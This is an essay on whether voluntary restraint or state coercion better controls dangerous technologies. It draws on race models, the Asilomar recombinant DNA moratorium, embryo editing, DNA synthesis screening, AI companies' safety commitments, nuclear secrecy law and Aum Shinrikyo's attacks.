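| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
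|---|---|---|
| **Company stops** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company continues** | 4 | 1 |

Suppose two rival companies are each deciding whether to stop developing a dangerous technology. If its rival stops, a company gets a payoff of 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If its rival continues, the company gets 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping. Each company therefore does better by continuing whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Sharing estimates doesn't help, because neither company is mistaken about anything.

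Now suppose a company that continues faces a certain penalty of 2. It then gets 2 if its rival stops and −1 if its rival continues, so stopping is better in both cases. Both companies stop and each gets 3. The threat leaves both better off, and neither is penalized. Any certain penalty above 1 has this effect. If the authorities caught only one offender in ten, the penalty would have to be above 10.

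The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If only one faces it, that company stops and gets nothing while its rival gets 4. A company's own safety pledge changes even less, because the company can break it when its rival continues.

In practice companies can cut corners by degrees, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this. Each of n teams chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, the team with the highest score wins, and the winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Giving up a little safety makes a team slightly more likely to win, but it makes winning slightly more dangerous. If nobody knows how capable any team is, these effects balance when

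s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Here μ is the range over which capability varies. The other factor, e, is the teams' "enmity", which runs from 0, when they don't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

When μ and enmity (e) both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams take every precaution, but five still have a 60% chance of disaster. These percentages depend entirely on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that friendlier relations may not be enough when many teams compete. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, or agreements that let them escape the race.

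### When do competitors want to be bound?

The economist Thomas Schelling found a similar problem in ice hockey. In 1969 a stick struck Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins in the head and injured his brain, yet his fellow professionals went on playing without helmets. Some were vain, and many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) repeats a quotation in *Newsweek* from one player, who admitted that it was foolish not to wear a helmet but said that he didn't because the others didn't. He added that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. The Taipei Times (2005) reports that players almost always favoured such a rule in secret ballots. In a later interview, *Thomas Schelling* (Steelman, 2005), Schelling described the case as one in which everyone "might wish to be compelled".

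AI executives have said something similar. In September 2026, the heads of leading companies backed a slowdown, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it.

Competitors want a rule that forces them all to develop safely only if they expect to gain from it. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely can expect 59 points each in total. Two who always develop unsafely can expect 68 each, as long as no disaster wipes out their winnings. If the risk of disaster is below about 13%, a rule requiring safety would therefore leave both players worse off. Everyone else might still want the rule, but they would have to overcome the companies' opposition.

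### If one laboratory stops, does another take its place?

Eliezer Yudkowsky believes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would probably kill everyone. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that stopping one company would achieve almost nothing. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, he writes, Google would replace him. If Google's founders ended its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies. Others would buy the chips, because the chipmaker Nvidia already has more customers than it can supply. Customers could presumably switch to other AI companies just as easily.

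Yudkowsky contrasts AI research with climate change, where closing one coal-fired power station means a little less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He argues that closing 5% of AI research would only delay the deaths caused by a superintelligence, not prevent 5% of them. He therefore wants a lawful ban that covers every country, and rejects private violence.

The argument is strongest when many rivals are close behind and can buy the same inputs. It is weaker for a laboratory whose staff have unique skills, because replacing them takes time. A delay can also be valuable if others use it to make the technology safer. Yudkowsky leaves out the possibility that a rival is racing only because it fears losing and might slow down if it saw a competitor halt.

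### Could companies police themselves?

Even if the companies need a binding rule, a state doesn't necessarily have to impose it. In hockey, for example, the league could require helmets without parliament. Schelling says that problems like the two-company game call for coercion, an enforceable contract, centralised choice, or some way of making each party's choice depend on everyone else's. Only coercion necessarily means force, and even then a private body can sometimes supply it.

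Repeated dealings can make each company's choice depend on the other's. Suppose each company promises to stop for as long as the other does, and to continue forever after any breach. A company that cheats gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, while two companies that keep their promises each get 3 every round. Keeping the promise is the better choice if, after each round, the chance of another is at least one in three. If a company can hide its cheating for four rounds, that chance has to be at least 76%. If the first company to cheat wins the market for good, there is no later round in which the other can punish it.

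*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a more realistic model, in which two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a slower, fixed rate. If the leading company gets too far ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. If the companies respond only to their current positions, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and restraint is the only stable outcome when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable, so each company may need only some assurance that the other will hold back.

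So profit-seeking companies can restrain themselves without a government, but the danger may have to be very high first. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both companies raced, and by 5% if both kept pace with safety research. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, racing together is more profitable unless the risk of disaster is above about 5% a year. A 4% annual risk would not make them slow down, though it would mean a one-in-three chance of disaster within a decade. The model includes only lost profits, so executives who care about other people's lives would slow down at a lower level of risk.

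Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to the Precipice* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about information. With two teams and μ and e equal to 1, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when everyone knows everyone's capability. The conclusions differ because the paper's teams run a single race and have made no promises, so they mainly learn how close their rivals are, while companies that have promised to hold back need information to catch cheats.

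A contract could set out such a promise. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) considers a proposal under which AI companies would all hire the same auditor, and each would pause certain work if any company's model failed a set of tests, so none would have to stop alone. The deal might count as an agreement to restrict output under competition law, although the independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies defend it. There is some reason to be suspicious of such deals, since Schelling points out that conspirators organising a monopoly need the same kind of discipline. If a company broke the contract, its rivals would probably have to ask a court to enforce it, so the companies' own rule would still depend on state coercion.

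*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) lists further obstacles, including mistrust, differing worldviews and the difficulty of making credible commitments. It suggests that a government mandate might even raise the companies' profits, because one developer's accident could turn the public against the whole industry.

### What the fishers and farmers did

The best evidence that people can hold themselves to limits comes from villages that share natural resources. In 1968 Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource will inevitably overuse it, and that outsiders must impose a solution. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues collected case studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems and found many exceptions. In her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she reports that some users make their own rules, follow them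 as long as they believe that most others do, watch one another, and punish offenders at their own expense.

Some groups do write and enforce their own rules, which simple economic theory doesn't predict. Everyone benefits from a good rule, including those who did nothing to write or enforce it, so the theory implies that a group that can't stop overfishing can't produce a fishing code either.

States sometimes do worse than the users. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999), in *Revisiting the Commons*, describe a modern irrigation system that the government of Nepal built to replace five systems run by farmers. It never reliably supplied more than two of the villages. They found that communities are more likely to govern themselves well under certain conditions:

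- The users get much of their living from the resource and care about its future.
- They have reliable signs of its condition, and its yield is fairly predictable.
- They agree on how it works and how their actions affect one another.
- They trust each other enough to begin with, and can monitor and punish cheaply.
- They have some freedom to make their own rules.

Fishers also managed better when they had the right to keep outsiders away.

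The leading AI companies meet some of these conditions, since they are few in number and have a strong interest in the industry's survival. But they have no reliable measure of how close a disaster is, disagree about the danger, can hide what their best systems can do, and have no right to exclude newcomers. A small group of specialist biologists might do better on trust and shared understanding, but would also struggle to control people outside the group.

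Fishers who take too much reduce their own future catch, whereas a company or laboratory that causes a catastrophe will mostly harm people who had no part in making its rules. Even a well-run group of companies or laboratories could therefore settle on a level of risk that suits only its members.

Ostrom and colleagues think the state can support self-government by bringing users together, giving them information and helping enforce the agreements they reach. They also favour letting many groups try different rules, because any one group may fail but they are unlikely to all fail disastrously. This is sensible for fisheries, where the damage from one bad rule usually stays local, but it would be a poor approach for laboratories handling a pathogen that could spread around the world.

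## How well has voluntary restraint worked?

Fishers and farmers often manage to limit themselves, but their mistakes cause only local harm. Scientists and technology companies have also tried to refrain from work whose dangers could spread much further. Their record is mixed, and the law usually played some background role.

### Recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. The virus was known to turn human cells in a dish cancerous. Microbiologists who heard about the plan urged Berg to call it off, and early in 1972 he did. Many researchers in the new field had trained as biochemists and knew little about protecting themselves or anyone else from infection, as Peterson (2010) explains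 in the case study *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*. Because they were too optimistic for lack of this knowledge, better-informed colleagues could persuade them.

Private persuasion became less adequate as the technique became easier. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). It asked scientists throughout the world to postpone two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One kind might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were worried about a "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile work.

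Many scientists protested the letter, but everyone complied with it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. That is better compliance than the unilateralist's curse would suggest. If 100 laboratories had each had an independent 1% chance of ignoring the letter, there would have been a 63% chance that at least one did.

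Several things helped the moratorium. The field was small, and the people asking for the pause included some of those with most to gain from continuing. They asked for a delay, not a permanent ban, and commercial products were still years away. Even in its first months, the moratorium had support beyond researchers' consciences. One supplier of the enzymes that cut DNA enclosed a printed notice forbidding customers to use them for the experiments named in the letter. In Britain, where a smallpox virus had escaped from a London laboratory the year before and killed two people, the Medical Research Council essentially banned the experiments.

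The pause was meant to last until scientists could agree on rules. In February 1975, about 150 people met to work them out at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Nearly all were molecular biologists, though 16 journalists and four lawyers also attended. The debate was fierce. Some didn't want to call any experiment hazardous because they feared the moratorium would become permanent. Others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists didn't appear to take the danger seriously. Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and matching the precautions to the grade. The biologist Sydney Brenner proposed a second safeguard, breeding bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

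Roger Dworkin, a law professor, told the scientists that courts could hold them liable for harm to others, and that the Department of Labor could regulate their laboratories as workplaces. Peterson thinks this talk added to the momentum for compulsory safety rules. The participants eventually voted for graded precautions and against doing the most dangerous experiments for the time being.

The participants had discussed how to do the research safely much more than whether to do it. The organisers had invited one well-known radical critic, Jonathan Beckwith, but he could not come, and they turned down the younger colleague he suggested. Most of the people who wrote the rules wanted to do the experiments, which is a weakness of self-regulation that can be hard to see when everyone complies.

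### Grants and a city ordinance

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines. An early draft was so much laxer than the recommendations that 48 biologists signed a protest. A committee tightened the draft before the NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. The agency had no statutory power to regulate anyone, and its guidelines applied only to its own staff and the people it funded. But it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold the money.

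Like the government contract discussed earlier, a grant with such a condition is an offer to a newcomer but may feel like a threat to a scientist whose laboratory has depended on NIH money for a decade. The guidelines did not cover companies that took no NIH money. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, partly closed that gap through licensing. He had the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA for sale only if their developers had followed the guidelines.

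Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, but none passed, partly because scientists lobbied to keep the subject with the NIH. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did legislate. In July 1976 its council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council also set up a review board of mostly ordinary citizens. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony and unanimously decided to let the research proceed under rules slightly stricter than those of the NIH.

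The council then voted 9–0 to pass the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). It made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, whoever funded the work, and banned the riskiest class of experiments. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories. The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong to write that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law. In 1981 the council extended the rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* quotes one councillor, Sandra Graham, as arguing that "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves".

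The research resumed in 1976 without any reported escapes. Workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the feared super-pathogens would not emerge, and the NIH gradually relaxed its guidelines.

The moratorium was a real but limited success. Scientists gave up certain experiments for about two years because other scientists asked them to, which shows that researchers will sometimes stop without an order. The episode doesn't show that restraint prevented a disaster, since the danger turned out to be small, or how long the moratorium would have held if the early results had been frightening and the work had stayed off limits for decades. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, remembered a warning that scientists were "close to mutiny" while they waited for the guidelines.

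### Edited embryos

Scientists have been much more cautious about editing the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, known as "germline" editing, than about gene therapy for a single patient, because later generations inherit the changes. A mistake would be terrible for a family but would not threaten millions of lives. The case shows how a strong professional consensus can fail.

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be "irresponsible" to use germline editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. Their statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), added that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The statement carried no penalty and left regulation to each nation.

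Eighteen months later, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, met two couples to discuss taking part in such an experiment. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twins whose DNA he had altered to try to protect them from HIV. A third edited child was born later.

A public relations specialist hired by He Jiankui listed about five dozen people outside the study who knew or suspected what he was doing, according to *The Untold Story of the ‘Circle of Trust’* (Cohen, 2019). One was the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, an adviser to He's biotechnology company. *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019) describes emails showing that Mello learned of the pregnancy and objected to the experiment, but did not report He and stayed on as an adviser. Colleagues' concerns had been enough to stop Berg in 1971, but they did not stop He, and alarmed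 colleagues abroad had no recognised authority to turn to.

The consensus may also have looked less firm to researchers in the field than it does in a summary. The next summit was meeting in Hong Kong when the news broke, and its organisers condemned He's experiment for its poor design, weak medical purpose and lack of transparency. But they also wrote, in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), that it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. An ambitious researcher could take such language to mean that the first person to try such an experiment would be early rather than wrong.

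In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine without a licence. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. According to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019), the court found that all three had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain". According to a commentary published by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, it is ridiculous to reduce the affair to unlicensed practice, but He's breaches of the rules on gene editing were not otherwise crimes in China.

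Since March 2021, China's criminal law has allowed up to seven years in prison for illegally implanting an edited embryo, as China Daily reported. A 2024 ethics guideline forbids all clinical research on germline editing, according to *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’* (2024). Scientists had already agreed on a norm, but the state made it properly enforceable only after one of them broke it. If the technology had been a pathogen that could kill millions, a law passed after the first violation would have come too late.

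### From a lone researcher to an industry

By 2025 companies were interested in embryo editing too. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes three American start-ups with such ambitions: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, which aims to show that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks (Stein, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, 2026).

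The purely medical market for embryo editing is tiny, because parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have a clinic screen their embryos and pick a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would be all but certain to pass the disorder to every embryo. The larger market would be for taller, healthier or cleverer children, if editing could ever produce them, and some entrepreneurs say so openly. At a meeting in Berkeley in 2025, the biologist Max Berry showed a slide describing germline modification as "only for enhancement". He also said a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three professional and industry bodies think the safety research alone would take more than a decade.

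In the United States, Congress has attached a rider of about 100 words to spending bills every year for about a decade. The rider prevents the FDA from considering any trial that involves an edited embryo, which makes such trials illegal in practice. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider has "held a line". But it would lapse if Congress left it out once, and it doesn't apply abroad. Bootstrap Bio has talked about running trials of gene editing in adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras, and Preventive has reportedly considered the United Arab Emirates. Tie has promised that Origin Genomics will work only in the United States and obey the law, but has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal prohibitions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein's”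 Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

The profession has responded by asking for more law. The same three bodies called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025. That November, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), they asked regulators to enforce existing bans and prevent medical tourism. They also asked funders and journals to deny recognition to anyone who breaks the rules. That sanction would hurt an academic, but it would hurt a company much less if its customers kept paying. A private body can do more through patents. The Broad Institute, which licenses some of the best editing tools, forbids licensees to use them on the human germline, although it would presumably need a court to enforce the ban against a company that ignored it.

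### DNA to order, and mirror bacteria

In 2009, several companies that make DNA to order founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members voluntarily screen both customers and the sequences they order. The members have estimated that they hold about 80% of the world market. They pay for the screening themselves, while a supplier outside the consortium can skip it and charge less. Laboratories can also buy machines to make DNA themselves. Someone who wants to cause destruction needs only one careless supplier, so covering 80% of the market gives much less than 80% of the protection that full coverage would.

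Governments have been slow to turn the code into law. In a 2024 framework, the United States told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, the same method that had worked for recombinant DNA. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, which left suppliers unsure what the government would expect of them. The British government's screening guidance of October 2024 is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would create a legal duty to screen, but the act cannot bind anyone until the Parliament and the member states agree on a text. Responsible suppliers have a commercial reason to want such a duty, because it would impose the same costs on their cheaper rivals.

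The closest successor to the Berg letter concerns mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that such an organism might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to try to make one and funders not to pay for it. Some of the 38 had been working towards making one themselves. Scientists continued the discussion at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025.

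Conditions for restraint are unusually good in the case of mirror bacteria. Nobody can build one yet, few laboratories could attempt it, and the work would take many years and a lot of grant money. Researchers can probably get most of the medical benefits of mirror-image molecules without making a living cell. But the norm has hardly been tested, since researchers give up little by stopping while the goal is still far away. Restraint was harder with recombinant DNA, because Berg and the others gave up experiments they could have done the following week.

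### The AI companies' promises

AI developers began to publish similar commitments in 2023. That September, Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to pause training or delay a release whenever its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Each agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below them. But the companies choose their own thresholds and largely judge for themselves whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI also wrote in the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

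Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, less than two and a half years after making them. The organisers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* criticise the company for this. The change has some justification, since a company that pauses alone may achieve little when rivals are close behind. But anyone could have made that argument in 2023, and the promise needed to hold under that kind of competition.

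A joint promise would be worth more, but American competition law may prevent companies from making one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that the companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

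The suit's claims are only allegations, and publicly supporting a slowdown is quite different from secretly agreeing to restrict output. Even so, AI companies have reason to fear legal trouble if they restrain themselves together, whereas the biologists at Asilomar had reason to fear it if they did not restrain themselves. The advocacy groups' suit in San Francisco shows that AI companies may also face legal trouble if they don't hold back.

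On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the most specific offer so far. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Next Web describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

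Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

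This disagreement about measurement is serious because AI companies lack the reliable signs that help fishers and farmers govern themselves. Without an agreed measure, neither a company nor its rivals could prove whether it had kept to a limit. The exchange is still encouraging, since one leading developer has named a possible limit and another has published data in reply. But neither document is binding, and an agreement between the two companies would not cover Google, Meta or the Chinese developers.

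### When does restraint hold?

The cases differ in how many people could break the norm, what they would gain, and whether anyone would notice.

| Case | Who could break the norm | What they would gain | Would others notice? | Who backs the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small circle of laboratories | Scientific priority | Usually, because scientists publish | The NIH, later the FDA and some cities |
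| Embryo editing | Many skilled laboratories and clinics | Fame, and perhaps a large market | Perhaps not before a birth | National laws, with gaps between countries |
| DNA synthesis | Suppliers outside the consortium | Lower costs | Seldom | Funders and official guidance |
| Mirror bacteria | A few specialist laboratories | Little so far | Probably, over years of work | Research funders |
| AI pauses | A few leaders, with others close behind | A lead in a huge market | Not easily | Mainly the companies themselves |

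Voluntary restraint has worked best where there were few actors, breaking ranks brought little profit, breaches were visible, and a funder or regulator could intervene. Having few actors is not enough without the other conditions. There are only a few leading AI companies, for example, and they still find it hard to stop. Visibility helps only if someone has the power to act. Dozens of people knew or suspected that He Jiankui was trying to create gene-edited babies, and he went ahead anyway. A funder has that power only as long as researchers need its money, so it can restrain academics much more easily than companies with rich investors.

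These lessons are plausible, but five cases cannot establish them. Even if each of the four conditions were simply present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, so the cases cannot show which condition mattered. All four were present in the recombinant DNA case. The cases are also not independent, because later scientists consciously copied Asilomar.

The evidence is also skewed, because historians and journalists write about restraint when it is dramatic, as in a public moratorium or a scandalous breach. A researcher who quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves no record, so successes may be much more common than they look. When a laboratory quietly breaks a norm without causing harm, that also goes unrecorded, and nobody can say whether such breaches outnumber the unrecorded successes. A more troubling gap is that none of these cases combined a proven ability to kill millions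 with a large private reward for going ahead, and none depended on the cooperation of someone who wanted a disaster.

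## What has state force achieved against dangerous private technology?

The danger of atomic bombs was obvious after August 1945, and the American government made their ingredients state property. It did not rely on companies to refrain voluntarily from building bombs, whereas biologists later asked one another to postpone certain experiments. No private atomic bomb has ever appeared, so nuclear technology looks like the clearest success for coercion, although it is harder to say how much of that success is due to the law.

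### State ownership of the atom

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all "fissionable material" in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, with compensation for existing owners. Private persons could not own a plant able to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time, and the Commission could supply researchers and hospitals only with amounts too small for a weapon. Nobody could transfer more than trivial quantities of mined uranium ore without a licence. The Act also banned building or acquiring an atomic weapon without authorisation.

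Congress also controlled knowledge. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, except what the Commission decided was safe to publish. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it was restricted even if no official had classified it. A physicist who worked out a bomb design alone would be holding restricted data. Anyone who disclosed such data intending to injure the United States could be executed if the jury recommended it. Disclosing it with "reason to believe" that it would help a foreign nation carried up to ten years in prison.

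Eight years later Congress wanted a private nuclear power industry, so the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own reactors under licence. The state kept title to the fuel and could supply it only on terms that kept users from building a weapon. Running an unlicensed reactor could mean five years in prison, and the government could also ask a court to stop a violation before it happened. Congress repealed state ownership of the fuel in 1964, but companies still need a licence to hold it.

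This sequence is a rough test of how much coercion was needed. Congress replaced a state monopoly with licences for private owners, and still no private bomb appeared. State ownership was therefore probably unnecessary, at least once the government had inspectors and a licensing system. Nobody has tried doing without the licences, so we don't know whether they were necessary.

### An article about the hydrogen bomb

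In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. That February *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, had sent the article, by the freelance writer Howard Morland, to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that it contained restricted data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine decided to publish it anyway. On 9 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred publication, and on 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, which he believed was the first of its kind against a publication in American history.

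Warren gave his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Morland said that he had used only public sources. Warren accepted that some of the information was public, but found that the article also contained vital concepts that were not. He thought that building a hydrogen bomb took a large, sophisticated industry and a team of scientists, so the article would not let anyone build one in a basement. But he worried that it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that would not work. He noted that in the late 1930s a French team made a simple oversight about chain reactions that no nuclear physicist spotted for about a year.

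He then reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage a cherished freedom but a later court could correct the error, whereas wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

This comparison leaves out the probabilities. By Warren's account, the article would at most have sped up some country's weapons programme, which is several steps away from annihilation. A judge who considers only the worst outcome, and not how much a publication raises its probability, will side with the government in every case about a sufficiently terrible weapon.

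The order held the magazine back for six months, but it did not bind others who knew or could guess the secret. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn to point out published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.* Charles Hansen, a private citizen, disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator. A Madison newspaper published that letter in full on 16 September, according to *The Progressive*'s *Wrestling with Leviathan*. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine ran Morland's article in November.

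The lawsuit may even have helped to spread the information. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a 1979 press report, described government experts as particularly upset about apparent leaks from their own secret court filings.

The unilateralist's curse is especially severe for secrets. The government needed everyone who had worked out the design to stay silent, and one letter was enough to make its effort fail. The failure seems to have done little harm, though. Christianson writes in *U.S. v. The Progressive* that none of the published articles contained much more than a general description, without the many details a designer would need. No private group has built a hydrogen bomb in the 47 years since.

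### Law or physics?

Bostrom notes that no non-state actor is believed ever to have possessed a nuclear weapon. He thinks humanity was lucky that the bomb's ingredients turned out to be so hard to make.

If Congress had passed no law, an amateur still could not have enriched uranium, but the contractors who ran the government's plants would have had the skill to build their own and could have sold the product. A rich group that could not enrich uranium might then have bought it. If the law had been just as strict but a battery and some glass had been enough to make a bomb, as in Bostrom's thought experiment, the law would have been almost useless, because inspectors can't visit every home.

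The difficulty of enrichment and the law together explain why no private group has built a nuclear weapon. Because enrichment is hard, few sites need guarding, and states guard them by law. Fissile material is a good point of control because a nuclear bomb can't be made without it, few plants can produce it, and hardly anyone has an innocent need for several kilograms of it in weapon-grade form. States could track uranium, which is much easier than identifying dangerous people. The law did nothing to limit governments, nine of which now have nuclear weapons.

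Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy private group, tried to get several kinds of weapons in the same few years. It looked for uranium ore in Australia and weapons of mass destruction in Russia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told*. It never had a nuclear bomb, but it made nerve gas in Japan from chemicals it bought through a front company.

### Aum Shinrikyo's weapons

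Aum began in 1984 as a yoga school. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that the world was heading for Armageddon and that killing the sect's enemies could save their souls. The sect attracted graduates of elite universities, including chemists and a physician, and had about $1 billion in assets, according to a staff report for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). In November 1989, sect members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the sect's opponents, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

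Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme came first and failed. Members travelled to Zaire in 1992 to look for a sample of Ebola virus, and the next year they released anthrax bacteria from their Tokyo headquarters. About 100 people complained of the fumes. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, calls the programme the most extensive biological weapons effort uncovered outside a state, and concludes that repeated failure did not deter the sect. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, used insiders' accounts to study the sect's difficulties in making both biological and chemical agents.

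The sect had more success with sarin, a nerve gas. On 27 June 1994 members sprayed it from a truck in the city of Matsumoto, near the lodgings of three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the sect. All three fell ill, and the court postponed its ruling. The attack killed eight people and injured more than 600, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025). Older accounts put the death toll at seven.

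On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo punctured bags of sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway. One newspaper counts 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured. *Voices of victims, their families and the bereaved* (2020), from Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, gives slightly lower figures because it counts as injured only people who received official relief payments.

These figures are far below the threshold for a catastrophe, but they could have been much higher. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate staff that tens of thousands might have died if the sect had not botched that batch of sarin and released it so crudely. The date also limited the harm. Schreiber (2026), a journalist who was following the sect at the time, points out that many commuters had stayed at home because 20 March fell between a Sunday and a public holiday.

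### Four months from evidence to raid

The Japanese police had warnings about the Aum sect. In April 1994 lawyers opposed to the sect told one prefecture's police that Asahara had been preaching about sarin. In July, after the Matsumoto attack, people living near an Aum compound in Yamanashi Prefecture complained of a strange smell. Officers went to the compound but left when the sect refused to let them in. Within a month of the attack, other police had traced purchases of the raw materials for sarin to a front company owned by the sect. But the investigators in Matsumoto were focused on a local resident who had nothing to do with the attack.

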